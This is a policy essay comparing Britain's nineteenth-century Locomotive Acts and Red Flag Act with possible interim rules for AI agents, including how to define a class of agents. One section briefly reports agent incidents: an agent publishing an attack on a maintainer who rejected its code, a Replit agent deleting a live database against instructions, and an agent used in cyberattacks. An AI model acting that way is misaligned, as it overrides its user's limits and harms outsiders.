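# Early Motor Vehicle Laws and Interim Rules for Autonomous AI Agents

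## The early motor laws, AI agents and the comparison between them

Between 1861 and 1934 the British Parliament passed a series of laws on self-propelled vehicles on public roads. The early laws covered steam engines that hauled wagons and worked farm machinery, while later ones covered ordinary motorists and introduced number plates, driving licences, compulsory insurance and the driving test. The best known is the Locomotives Act of 1865, or "Red Flag Act", which required a person on foot to carry a red flag ahead of every steam engine on the road.

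Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited the Red Flag Act since at least 2015, some as a partial model and some as a warning. Governments now have to decide how to treat AI agents, systems that take actions themselves in pursuit of a goal, when the agents drive on city streets or deal with strangers online. Like Parliament in 1865, governments have to decide before anyone knows how much harm the machines will do or how fast they will change. Britain offers the fullest comparison because its laws were the strictest and Hansard, the official record of Parliament, preserves the debates. American states mostly began regulating motor vehicles after 1900.

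### The laws in order

| Year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | Locomotive Act: at least two people in charge of an engine; 10 mph in the country, 5 mph in towns | |
| 1865 | Locomotives Act ("Red Flag Act"): three people, one of them 60 yards ahead with a red flag; 4 mph and 2 mph | |
| 1878 | Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act: no flag, but one person still walks at least 20 yards ahead | |
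| 1894 | | Vermont: a person goes an eighth of a mile ahead of any steam carriage (repealed two years later) |
| 1896 | Locomotives on Highways Act: vehicles under three tons escape the earlier Acts; 14 mph at most | |
| 1901 | | New York: registration, with the owner's initials on the vehicle. Connecticut: 15 mph outside cities, 12 mph inside |
| 1903 | Motor Car Act: registration, number plates, driving licences; 20 mph | Massachusetts: first plates issued by a state |
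| 1930 | Road Traffic Act: end of the 20 mph limit; compulsory third-party insurance | |
| 1934 | Road Traffic Act: 30 mph in built-up areas; driving test | |

The Acts of 1861, 1865 and 1878, together called the Locomotive Acts, regulated engines on the roads by requiring people to attend them. UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* required at least two people to drive or conduct an engine, and another if it drew more than two wagons. Hansard's *Second reading* (1865) records that the Earl of Hardwicke, moving the next bill in the House of Lords, proposed requiring a third person to go in front and cutting the speed limits by more than half.

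The UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* created a new class, the "light locomotive", for vehicles that weighed under three tons unladen, drew no more than one other vehicle and gave off no visible smoke or vapour. The Act exempted these vehicles from the earlier restrictions and treated them as carriages, while heavier engines stayed under the old rules. It also set a new speed limit, which the Local Government Board, a government department, could lower by regulation.

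The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903* required every car to carry a number that could be traced to an entry in a county's register, and every driver to hold a licence. The licence was easy to get, because a council had to grant one to any resident of 17 or over who paid five shillings, unless a court had disqualified the applicant. The UK Parliament's *Road Traffic Act 1930* added protection for "third parties", the people whom someone else's vehicle might injure. It also abolished the 20 mph limit, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, which describes the Road Traffic Act 1934 as a hasty response to public alarm over road deaths. Those deaths reached 7,343 in 1934, when fewer than 2.5 million vehicles were in use. The 1934 Act's new speed limit could not start at once. Commercial Motor's *The Road Traffic Act, 1934, Now Law* (1934) warned that highway authorities would need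 months to survey their areas and decide on the signs.

In the United States, it is less clear which state regulated automobiles first. *Setting Speed Limits*, a Connecticut history page, calls Connecticut's Act of 21 May 1901 the first state law to do so. But New York's governor had signed a registration law on 25 April, according to Fabry (2016) in *Time*, and Vermont had legislated on steam carriages in 1894. Connecticut has a stronger claim to the first speed limits than to the first regulation in general. New York required owners to supply their own lettering, at least three inches high. State-issued plates began with Massachusetts in 1903, and by 1918 all 48 contiguous states were issuing them, according to Delaware's Division of Motor Vehicles.

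### Two common errors about the Red Flag Act

The Lords who debated the Act of 1865 talked about farming and traction engines, heavy steam engines that pull loads by road. People often describe the Act as a law against the motor car, but motor cars did not yet exist. The bill allowed engines up to 9 feet wide and 14 tons. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two traction engines, complained that the restrictions then in force hardly let him move them between farms five miles apart. Hardwicke presented his bill as a relief for engine owners because it removed a local power to ban the engines, which he said had almost put a stop to them.

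The petrol car arrived about twenty years later. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced the internal combustion engine to the public between 1882 and 1886, as the law student Keith Lindsey (2026) notes in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. Their cars fell under the Act because Parliament had applied the rules to every locomotive moved by steam "or any other than Animal Power". A one-ton car of the 1890s therefore had the same legal status as a fourteen-ton engine.

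The other error is the date the flag requirement ended. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) and Lindsey both give 1896, but the UK Parliament removed the requirement in 1878 and instead required a person to walk at least twenty yards ahead of the engine and help horses past "in case of need". This change applied to England and Wales, and Parliament amended the Scottish law in a separate Act the same year. Some county authorities then exceeded their powers by keeping the flag through local byelaws. West Sussex also wanted a second man with a flag behind the engine.

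Petrol cars were never subject to England's national flag requirement, which ended before they existed. Until 1896, however, they had to have a person walking in front and keep to four miles an hour. The difference matters because a flag costs almost nothing, while a walker must be paid and holds the car to walking pace, which removes most of the reason for owning it.

### AI agents, public space and interim rules

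An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, with little or no human approval of each step. A program that sends an email, reads the answer and replies to it is acting as an agent, but one that drafts an email for its user to check and send is not, because the user approves the action. Walsh, an AI researcher, defined autonomous systems more loosely, as anything with "some sort of freedom to act independently". His example was the self-driving car, which does not choose its destination but does choose how to get there. He expected lawyers to need a much more exact definition.

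That example has since become ordinary in parts of the United States. A passenger gives a driverless taxi an address, and the car decides on its lane, its speed and when to give way. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer count ten American cities that have authorised such cars and complain that the number is so low.

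Other agents are software with no body, and they act through computers and online services. An agent asked to find a used car within a budget can search the listings, write to sellers, bargain over the price, fill in the forms and pay. In 2015 Walsh imagined a similar case, in which a bot sent to negotiate for a new car might have to bargain with a dealer's bot. By late 2026 software agents carry out tasks like these for their users, and a private seller who answers the messages may not know that a machine wrote them.

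The taxi and the car-buying program both act in public space, meaning a place open to anyone, whether a street or an online service. The people who meet a machine there have not agreed to deal with it and may know nothing about it. Parliament made a similar distinction in the Locomotive Acts, which governed engines on turnpikes and other public roads but not a ploughing engine while it worked in a field. By the same reasoning, an agent that sorts a company's own invoices is not acting in public until it starts writing to strangers.

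An interim rule is meant to hold only until more is known or the technology has settled. The surest sign of one is an expiry clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Britain's locomotive law had something of this kind. When a new bill on road steamers came before the Lords in 1871, Earl Grey said that if it failed he hoped the House "would refuse to renew the existing Act", according to Hansard. Lawmakers can get part of the same effect by leaving a number for officials to adjust, as Parliament did with the speed ceiling of 1896. An intention to repeal is weaker than either, because a rule with no expiry date and no one assigned to review it stays in force until legislators find the time and the votes to end it.

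### The red flag in arguments about AI

Walsh's paper is an early use of the comparison, and it is sympathetic to the purpose of the motor laws. Walsh thought that the Act of 1865 restricted vehicles more than safety required, and he suspected the railways of profiting from it. But he accepted the principle behind the flag, that until society had adjusted to a new technology, "the public had a right to be forewarned of potential dangers". He therefore proposed a law requiring autonomous systems to identify themselves. He meant it for the dangerous period of first adoption, and thought that society might well repeal it once AI systems had become the norm.

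To show what happened on the roads after 1896, Walsh cites figures for 1926, when Britain had about 1.7 million vehicles and 134,000 serious injuries, or one injury for every 13 vehicles. This rate shows how dangerous the early motor age was, but it cannot show that a flag or a walker would have made it safer, because there is no comparable rate for the years when those rules were in force.

Bronwyn Howell drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Howell treats the man with the flag as a textbook case of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should be careful with an innovation until it knows more about the effects. But Howell argues that regulators can only take precautions against dangers they already recognise. Officials knew that horses could bolt and that speed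 made this worse, so they slowed the car down, even though a trained driver had more control over a car than a coachman had over a frightened horse. The rule therefore delayed the gains from faster travel. It also gave bystanders a false sense of security, since people who could count on a flagman had no need to learn how to behave around fast vehicles. Howell suspects that American and European AI rules similarly rely on tools borrowed from technologies whose risks are better understood.

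The history in this argument is shaky. Howell puts the flagman in front of petrol cars in the late nineteenth century, which is the first of the common errors. The Lords were worried about horses meeting engines on narrow roads, and the person in front was there partly to help the animals past, so Parliament was not simply transferring a fear of horses to a machine that had little to do with them. The point about false security does not depend on the dates and deserves more attention. It is also the main disagreement between Howell and Walsh. Walsh thinks a warning protects people while they adjust, and Howell thinks it can keep them from adjusting. Howell offers no accident figures that would settle the matter.

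Lindsey discusses California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required risk assessments and a means of full shutdown for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Lindsey compares it with older American laws on steamboats, food and meat, which he thinks did too little to prevent harm, and with the Red Flag Act, which he thinks caused harm. He mainly criticizes Parliament for writing rules for huge steam engines without foreseeing light vehicles, and for keeping both under the same restrictions for decades. He argues that regulators who act "too hard, too early" may do more damage than the technology would have done.

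Lindsey supports regulating AI, with rules that draw on technical expertise, are reviewed regularly and have overseers independent of the industry. His account of S.B. 1047 also complicates the parallel with the Locomotive Acts. The 1865 definition came to cover cars, which nobody had foreseen, whereas the California bill would have stopped covering powerful models as cheaper computing brought them below its $100 million threshold. Lindsey does not discuss the fact that S.B. 1047 was aimed at companies that develop AI models, while the Locomotive Acts dealt with the use of machines on public roads. The old laws are therefore a closer match for rules on agents that act in public than for the bill he examines.

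On the central historical claim, Lindsey reports that commentators "then and since" have blamed the Acts for a three-decade delay that cost Britain its early lead in cars. In a footnote, he acknowledges that proving them right is "beyond the scope of this Note" and says his argument needs only the opinion to exist. His warning therefore rests on what people have said about the Acts. Thirty years is too long a delay for the petrol car, which had been on sale for only about a decade when Parliament freed it from the Acts. Any longer delay would have to be to steam vehicles.

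In September 2026, amid alarm over incidents with rogue AI, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Frazier and Thierer argue against delay without mentioning the early flag laws. In 2017, Congress considered two bills that would have helped driverless cars spread, and passed neither. More than 278,000 people died in American traffic between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, and they do not estimate how many the bills would have prevented, so the figure is little help in measuring the harm done by the delay. Their reasoning still means that a drafter has to count all accidents, not just those the new machine causes. If the machine is safer than what it replaces,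 a rule that keeps it off the road can reduce the accidents it causes but increase the total.

According to Hansard, at some point between the Acts of 1865 and 1878 an MP with his own locomotives bill told the Commons that the first aim should be the safety and convenience of the public, and the second the expansion of industry. Each of the early motor laws can be tested against these aims by asking whether it reduced harm and whether it delayed the adoption of the machines.

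## Deciding what harm a rule answers and which machines it covers

### Steam carriages and tolls in the 1830s

British law on road vehicles grew out of a dispute about tolls, a generation before the Locomotive Acts. In the 1820s and 1830s several inventors ran steam carriages on turnpikes, roads whose trustees charged travellers for the upkeep. Goldsworthy Gurney, the best known of them, took out his patent in 1825. Sir Charles Dance later ran three of Gurney's carriages between Cheltenham and Gloucester four times a day, according to Grace's Guide, an industrial history website. Sir William Molesworth, who supported Gurney and presented his petition to the House of Commons in 1834, said that in four months of 1831 the carriages on that road took 3,000 people over 4,000 miles at half the stagecoach fare, with no accident from mechanical failure, according to Hansard.

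In July 1831 an MP complained of local road bills that charged a steam carriage 11 shillings where other four-wheeled carriages paid 2, and Hansard records that MPs disagreed over whether any difference was fair. Stuart Wortley thought that steam carriages, with eight wheels instead of four, did more damage to the road. Sir M. W. Ridley called the 11 shillings preposterous but wanted steam carriages to pay something extra, because horse carriages paid a government duty and steam carriages did not. He had also seen several accidents in which steam carriages frightened horses. Colonel Torrens answered that the Gloucester carriage had caused no accidents and that horses on the road were getting used to it. Molesworth later attributed the tolls to farmers' fear that steam would replace horses, which would cut the demand for oats and bring down rents.

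The Commons appointed a select committee, whose report appears in *Rail Roads and Steam-Carriages* (2017), a transcript of a newspaper of the time. The committee concluded that steam carriages were safe for passengers and would wear the roads less than horse-drawn coaches. But it admitted that its view of road wear was "founded more on theory" than on experience, and that some of the evidence came from interested parties. It therefore advised against permanent rules in favour of steam and proposed an interim rule instead. Parliament would suspend the hostile tolls for three years and let trustees charge a large steam carriage as much as a four-horse coach, and a small one as much as a two-horse carriage. The Commons passed a bill to change the tolls, but the House of Lords rejected it.

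The committee also criticized trustees who set the toll by the number of wheels, which they had chosen because anyone could count them. The count was a poor measure of damage, because a load spread over eight wheels damages a road less than the same load on four. Operators therefore paid more for the less damaging design. The toll also discouraged them from putting the engine and the passengers on separate carriages, an arrangement the committee expected the public to prefer until steam had proved safe.

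When another toll bill reached the Lords in 1836, the Marquess of Salisbury first wanted a select committee to hear people whose interests it might affect. After the bill's sponsor objected, Salisbury said the inquiry was needed to protect the public from accidents, according to Hansard. An earlier draft had limited the size of boilers. Lord Lyndhurst had a petition about this from another patentee of steam carriages, and said a carriage with a larger boiler was already running near London. The limit might have made travel safer, but it would also have forced one builder's carriage off the road while others kept running.

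Historians disagree with the inventors about how much the tolls mattered. Francis Maceroni, who had his own steam carriage, wrote in 1836 that coach proprietors, country gentlemen and magistrates had conspired to impose them. The historian T. R. Nicholson, cited in F. T. Evans's 1998 paper on why the steam carriages failed, found that punitive tolls did exist around 1831 but became less of a problem within a few years. Many major routes never had them. Turnock, in a history of transport, doubts that friendlier trustees could have established steam on the roads, and notes that the railways quickly eliminated competition. The tolls were therefore a real grievance on some roads but probably did not cause steam carriages to fail across the country.

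### The 1861 Act and the Home Secretary's power

Tolls also prompted the first Locomotive Act. In the 1850s a Manchester operator used a traction engine to haul coal about seven miles into the city. The Earl of Caithness gave the Lords the costs, which Hansard reports:

| Cost per ton of coal | By horse | By engine |
|---|---|---|
| Haulage | 3s. 6d. | 2s. |
| Tolls | 3½d. | 4s. |
| Total | 3s. 9½d. | 6s. |

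The engine did the work for little more than half the price, but the tolls made it more expensive overall. Elsewhere the law charged engines too little. According to Hansard, one MP pointed out in 1859 that an engine could travel from London to Edinburgh without paying a penny. Engines were already legal on the roads, and the bill's promoters mainly wanted Parliament to decide what engines should pay.

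The Home Secretary, Sir George Lewis, opposed the 1859 version because he thought the evidence too thin. Operators had tried the engines only on a narrow scale, and the Board of Trade's engineer doubted that this was enough experience. When the Commons returned to the subject in 1860, Hansard records that one member described the bill as "merely intended as a tentative measure" and another called the engines an experiment. Because they were uncertain, members considered letting a minister stop an engine. A supporter argued that the engines then hauling coal in the north seemed harmless, but that someone might bring a new and dangerous type into London. The ordinary remedy, prosecuting the owner for causing a nuisance, was slow. An opponent replied that Parliament should treat dangerous engines as it treated theft, by defining the offence and leaving the courts to punish it, rather than by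 letting a minister prohibit them.

The supporters won, and section 5 of the 1861 Act, as UK Parliament publishes it, let the Home Secretary prohibit a type of engine on every highway, prohibit all engines in a district, or restrict them in any other way he thought necessary. He could act whenever engines appeared to him to cause excessive wear or to be "dangerous or inconvenient to the Public", without waiting for an accident or court ruling. He could change or cancel an order at any time, and anyone who broke one faced a fine of up to £10.

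The Commons refused to give towns a similar power. MPs voted 103 to 32 against an amendment that would have required an engine owner to get a licence from every borough on the route, according to Hansard. Colonel Wilson Patten told them about a man who had travelled north through England with a dogcart, passing freely through one town and going to prison in the next. He said borough licences would stop engines altogether.

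*The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982) credits the promoters of steam with doing more than anyone else to get the Act passed. The Act gave steam vehicles the same tolls as horse traffic, and the number of steam vehicles on the roads grew faster as a result.

### Why Parliament replaced the power in 1865

From 1862 local opponents used section 5 to keep engines off the roads by day. John Agnew, who has studied these "Banning Orders", writes that in some districts a ploughing engine could not legally travel by road from one field to the next in daylight. Sir George Grey, by then Home Secretary, described the procedure to the Commons on 26 April 1865, according to Hansard. He acted when local people complained and magistrates supported them, after the county's chief constable had looked into the facts. His orders never forbade the engines entirely, and usually let them travel from ten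 or eleven at night until six or seven in the morning.

Grey's account and Hardwicke's complaint that the power had almost put a stop to the engines can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Contractors moved steam ploughs from farm to farm, and Lord Kinnaird told the Lords that it was very hard to get one into a field in the dark. For that trade, permission to travel only at night was close to a ban. Grey thought the farmers' complaint reasonable. Kinnaird may not have faced the difficulty himself, since he had a farm between Dundee and Perth and Agnew reports that the Home Secretary made no orders in Scotland.

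Grey also had less discretion in practice than the Act gave him. He told a delegation in February 1865 that he felt bound to make an order once a chief constable confirmed the complaint. Agnew describes orders that a minority of local people had obtained, including one at Eastry in Kent. Parliament had intended the power for emergencies, but residents had come to use it routinely to keep engines off their roads by day.

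The 1865 bill replaced the power with precautions that applied everywhere: a third person, lower speeds, lights at night, and limits on width and weight. According to Hansard, the Earl of Carnarvon objected that the bill removed the most valuable safeguard in the old Act. Farmers and engine owners accepted the new burdens because they could then work by day. Their costs also became predictable, since the wages of a third man were easier to calculate than which district would close its roads next.

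Officials still had discretion in the towns. Grey was willing to give up his own power but wanted municipal authorities to have a power of their own, and the bill that reached the Lords put engines in towns under local control. Agnew notes new orders within months of the Act in London, Cambridge, Dover, Bury St Edmunds and Stoke-upon-Trent. One order allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning.

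### The harms that MPs alleged and their evidence

The 1865 debates contain a fairly complete list of the harms people blamed on the engines. Most of the evidence was what members had seen near their own homes.

| Alleged harm | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened horses | Joseph Henley said that less spirited horses became timid when they saw an engine; Caithness conceded some danger | Rochester and Chatham certified seven years of use without an accident; Caithness had driven 160 miles without frightening a horse |
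| Blocked lanes | Engines could be 9 feet wide, and some lanes were only 12 to 14 feet | Some horse-drawn farm machines were wider, and an engine could reverse |
| Worn roads | John Greenwood had watched an engine at work in his neighbourhood; ratepayers would bear the cost of repairs | Caithness had said in 1861 that the feet of horses drawing heavy loads did more damage |
| Broken bridges | Henley said that many country bridges were weak | None offered, but Henley named no bridge that an engine had broken |
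| Deaths | Grey said that fatal accidents had occurred | None offered, but Grey gave no number, place or cause |

None of the speakers said how many engines were in use or how far they travelled, so nobody could compare the engines with horse traffic. Grey's report of deaths was the most serious evidence but also the vaguest. The Rochester certificate came closest to a measurement because it covered a definite place and period, but it gave no mileage. The town also had a reason to speak well of traction engines, because it was home to Thomas Aveling, a leading maker of them.

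The problem with engines in narrow lanes could be shown without accident records. A nine-foot engine in a twelve-foot lane leaves three feet, too little for a cart to pass. MPs rejected an amendment that would have kept engines off roads less than twenty feet wide, after Sir William Miles warned that it would exclude them from Devon and Somerset. They also declined to say which vehicle had to back up. Greenwood raised the narrow roads again at the final Commons stage in May, according to Hansard, but the House passed the bill anyway. Parliament wrote its most elaborate precautions for frightened horses, where the evidence conflicted, and left drivers to deal with the simplest problem, passing in narrow lanes.

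These harms also differed in how long they were likely to last. Several members said that horses were growing used to engines. If so, precautions to protect horses would become less necessary each year. But damage to roads and bridges would increase as engines became more common. An expiry date therefore suits a rule against the first kind of harm much better than a rule against the second.

Some MPs wanted to rely on compensation instead. Mr Warner argued that the owner's liability for accidents was the public's real protection. Grey did not go that far, but he added a clause that preserved the right to sue. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), the court held the owner of a traction engine liable after sparks from the engine set fire to a haystack. Such liability can cover harms that a list of precautions leaves out, but it compensates the victim only after the damage.

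### Who wanted the Red Flag Act

Many modern accounts attribute the 1865 Act to rival industries. On the Act's 150th anniversary, The Independent (2015) wrote that it followed "intense lobbying" by horse-drawn carriage operators and the railways. Walsh's suspicion of the railways is a milder version of the same claim.

The parliamentary record suggests that advocates of steam engines, rather than the railways, were behind the bill. Hansard records that three MPs brought it in to regulate locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". Its supporters talked about ploughing and haulage, and several owned or had driven engines. Agnew also finds that campaigning and lobbying produced the Act, but the campaign he describes was against the daytime bans. If the railways had wanted to keep steam off the roads, they would have had little reason to support a bill that abolished the Home Secretary's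 power to prohibit it.

Railway influence is still possible. Companies could have lobbied in private, and some members may have wanted the lower speed limits for reasons they did not give. But anyone making the claim needs evidence from the 1860s, and much of its plausibility comes from the 1830s, when turnpike trustees imposed prohibitive tolls on steam carriages and coach owners stood to lose business to them. Even then, the railways had little control over landowners. In December 1830, landowners in Northamptonshire resolved that the planned London and Birmingham Railway was unnecessary because coaches already made the journey at ten miles an hour.

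The evidence best supports the view that farmers and engine owners asked for the Act and accepted strict precautions to get it through a Parliament worried about safety. Their support is not much evidence of whether the precautions were good, but it does show that an industry may request a rule that burdens it.

### What counted as a locomotive

In 1861 Lord Redesdale complained that the bill did not define a locomotive. The 1865 Act defined it as a vehicle propelled by steam or any power other than animal power, so makers could not escape the rules by switching to another fuel. But this definition covered only what moved the vehicle, while the harms raised in the debates came from its weight, width, noise and smoke.

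The courts applied the definition to a very small machine in 1881, before petrol cars existed. Sir Thomas Parkyns had ridden a pedal tricycle fitted with a small steam engine, and magistrates fined him a shilling. In *Parkyns v Preist* he argued that Parliament could not have meant a machine that nobody had built in 1865, but the High Court ruled that the tricycle was a locomotive. In October 1895 magistrates at Farnham fined John Henry Knight over a petrol car that weighed about 250 kilograms.

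A Mr Arnold made the same defence at Tunbridge Wells early in 1896. His lawyer added that the government department responsible had admitted the Act was not intended for horseless carriages. The magistrates convicted Arnold, according to *The Not Quite So Fast and the Furious*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution. They said it was not for them to consider what Parliament might do in future.

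Courts treated other old statutes the same way. In *Cannan v Earl of Abingdon* (1900), a judge had to decide whether the toll for a "carriage" on a bridge over the Thames applied to a bicycle. He accepted that Parliament had not thought of bicycles but held that the Act's wording covered them. A drafter should therefore expect courts to apply broad words to later inventions, even when the legislature clearly never considered them.

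Only Parliament could narrow the class of machines covered, and it took fifteen years from the tricycle case to do so. In June 1895 George Shaw Lefevre, a minister, told the Commons that the Act "practically prohibited" in Britain the kind of light carriage already used in Paris. According to Hansard, his bill would have exempted vehicles of up to two tons that did not pull loads. The bill lapsed when the government fell that summer, and the next government's Act of 1896 set the limit at three tons.

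The light class of 1896 matched the harms much better. The weight limit protected roads and bridges, the limit of one trailer prevented long trains of wagons, and the ban on visible smoke and vapour reduced the risk of frightening horses. UK Parliament's text excludes water, fuel and "accumulators", or batteries, from the weight, so heavy batteries did not disqualify an electric car. A vehicle and its trailer together could weigh up to four tons. Councils could still keep light vehicles off bridges that the vehicles might damage.

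By 1916 the dividing line had moved, and a locomotive was roughly a vehicle that weighed more than five tons or drew more than one trailer (Commercial Motor, *The Law of Locomotives*, 1916). Weight remained a reasonable guide to road damage but was a poor guide to collisions, which became the main danger once light vehicles could travel fast.

### Harms from AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on AI agents has some of the same gaps as the evidence of 1865. The best-documented incidents on the street involve Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled its software in December. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing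 minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The federal road safety agency opened investigations into both the school bus violations and the collision.

The school bus reports are stronger evidence for a rule than the collision. They show the same fault repeatedly, on video, in a situation where the law specifies what every driver must do. A single collision cannot show whether the car did better or worse than a human driver would have.

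Online, the harms are more varied and harder to count. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude as an agent to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets, and the model carried out most of the attack work. Anthropic had the best view of these attacks, but it had a commercial interest in how the public understood them. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used free software project, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh's case is close to that of a rider who meets an engine in a lane, because he had never agreed to deal with an agent.

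Other well-known failures hurt the person who chose to use the agent. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Contract or consumer law can deal with that kind of loss. A rule for public space is better justified when the victim is outside the transaction, as Shambaugh was.

### Who is asking for rules on agents

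Several of the groups asking for rules would profit from them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon while presenting itself as an ordinary browser operated by a person. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and stay off sites that do not admit them. It also earns a great deal from advertisements, which an agent can ignore, and has its own shopping assistant. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Perplexity would also sell the most under that rule.

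Like the turnpike trustees, a large online shop in this position maintains a place the public uses, faces real costs and risks, and can set terms that keep a rival out. A law that requires agents to identify themselves but lets every site refuse them could have the same effect as the 11-shilling toll.

The Teamsters union has supported bills to require a human in driverless trucks. Its members drive for a living, so the requirement would protect their jobs whether or not it prevented accidents. School districts, which have no product to sell, want driverless cars to stop for school buses. Companies that run driverless cars generally prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, for much the same reason Wilson Patten gave when he described the dogcart. Not all AI developers oppose regulation either. Anthropic endorsed California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety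 plans, something Anthropic was already doing.

An interested party can still be right. The committee of 1831 heard mostly from people who built steam carriages, so it noted their interest and recommended a trial that would produce better evidence. For agents, a legislature could similarly ask each group for records that others can check, such as the miles driven as well as the number of accidents, or the number of purchases as well as the number of complaints.

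### Drawing the class for agents

Current law has no common definition of an AI agent. The oldest relevant term in American law is "electronic agent", from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that 49 states have adopted. It covers any automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. The purpose was to make contracts binding when computers conclude them, and a broad definition does little harm there. Basing safety duties on the same definition would repeat the mistake of 1865 by covering even an ordinary web shop that confirms orders automatically.

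The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an "AI system" partly by its ability to operate with some autonomy, but has no separate class for agents. Under the more exact definition in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it with a view to stepping in immediately.

A drafter who wants a class for agents can choose among at least four tests.

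**Weight and speed** are a suitable test for machines on the street because they indicate how badly a collision could hurt someone, and an inspector can measure them. Virginia's 2017 law on delivery robots covered those weighing up to 50 pounds, while Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed up to 550 pounds and limited speed on pavements to 12 mph. The test does not work for software, which has no weight.

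**Degree of autonomy** is how much the machine does without a person. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a standard scale for cars from 0 to 5. A robotaxi is at level 4, meaning that it needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions. Software agents have no equally settled scale. A company might also avoid a rule based on autonomy by adding an approval button that users press without reading. A larger problem is that autonomy is only loosely related to harm, since a fully independent agent might only sort photographs.

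A test based on **what the agent can do** is the closest equivalent to the weight test of 1896. The law would list powers that can hurt outsiders, such as moving a heavy object among people, spending money or writing to strangers, and attach duties to each. The weakness is that a company can change an agent's powers overnight with a software update, whereas the weight of a three-ton engine did not change.

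Several AI laws use **training compute**, the number of calculations used to build a model, as their test. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the vetoed California bill used 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the figure before release, but it measures the model, and one model can power thousands of agents with very different jobs. Like the phrase "any other than Animal Power", it describes what drives the machine and gives little information about what the machine does to people nearby.

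Four imaginary agents show how much the choice matters. A delivery robot weighs 80 pounds and travels on pavements at 4 mph. A robotaxi weighs two tons and carries passengers without a driver. A shopping agent writes to sellers and can spend up to $500 without asking its user. A customer service bot answers questions from a shop's customers and passes all refund requests to an employee. Suppose the weight test covers machines above Pennsylvania's limits and the compute test starts at 10²⁵ operations.

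| | Weight and speed | Autonomy | What it can do | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Outside | Covered | Covered, with light duties: it can trip people or block a pavement | Probably outside |
| Robotaxi | Covered | Covered | Covered, with heavy duties: it can kill | Probably outside |
| Shopping agent | Outside | Covered | Covered: it spends money and writes to strangers | Covered if it runs on a leading model |
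| Customer service bot | Outside | Covered | Outside: it only answers people who contact the shop | Covered if it runs on a leading model |

The compute test gives the strangest result because it probably leaves out the robotaxi, the only one of the four machines that could easily kill someone, and may include a bot that gives customers a shop's opening hours. The autonomy test covers all four, so it does not help a drafter decide which machines need stricter rules. A test based on weight and speed sensibly separates the robotaxi from the delivery robot but misses both software agents.

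Testing what an agent can do sorts all four roughly by danger, but the test takes more work to apply. If the shop lets its bot pay refunds, the bot can spend money and enters the class that day. The law would have to make the shop responsible for noticing the change. A practical rule could use weight and speed for machines on the street, a list of powers for software, and compute only for duties on the companies that train models.

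Whichever test a legislature chooses, someone will build an agent that meets it but poses none of the danger the rule is meant to prevent, as happened with Parkyns's tricycle. In 1881 no official could exempt the tricycle. An interim rule could let a regulator exempt a type of agent for a limited time, through a published order that gives reasons. The history of section 5 suggests keeping this power separate from any power to ban, so that exemptions do not depend on the officials who receive complaints.

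## Requiring a human attendant

In 1865 farmers and engine owners accepted a third crew member in return for the right to move engines by day. At least three people had to drive or conduct the engine, with a fourth if it pulled more than two wagons. Whenever it moved, one of the three had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag "constantly displayed". This attendant had to warn anyone riding or driving a horse about the engine, signal the engine driver to stop if necessary, and help the animal past.

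An attendant could give warning best from a distance, but had to be close to the engine to help a frightened horse. The bill required the engine to stop as well when anyone with a horse signalled. MPs also required an attendant for ploughing engines, which could plough within 25 yards of a road only if someone stood in the road to signal the driver and help horses past.

### Sixty yards and the origin of the flag

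The bill that the Commons considered in April 1865 put the attendant at least sixty yards ahead of the engine, and Hansard records a long argument about the distance. Mr Fellowes wanted a hundred yards. John Hardy agreed, because a carriage driven fast down a narrow lane might reach the engine before anyone could act. Sir William Miles replied that the engine driver often would not be able to see a man so far off. Sir Edward Dering doubted that any single distance could be right, since a straight country road might need a hundred yards and a winding lane much less. Sir Baldwin Leighton was more worried that the attendant would be distracted, and said that unless the law made him walk ahead, he would usually be talking to the man on the engine.

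Sir John Shelley then proposed changing "less" to "more", which would turn sixty yards from a minimum into a maximum. He won by 90 votes to 32, and the House rejected the hundred yards by 73 to 35.

The difference affected how much warning oncoming traffic got. Suppose an oncoming carriage travelling at 10 mph passes the attendant while the engine follows him at 4 mph. If the carriage does not slow down, it meets the engine after about 15 seconds when the attendant is a hundred yards ahead, 9 seconds when he is sixty yards ahead, and less than 1 second when he is five yards ahead, which Shelley's wording allowed.

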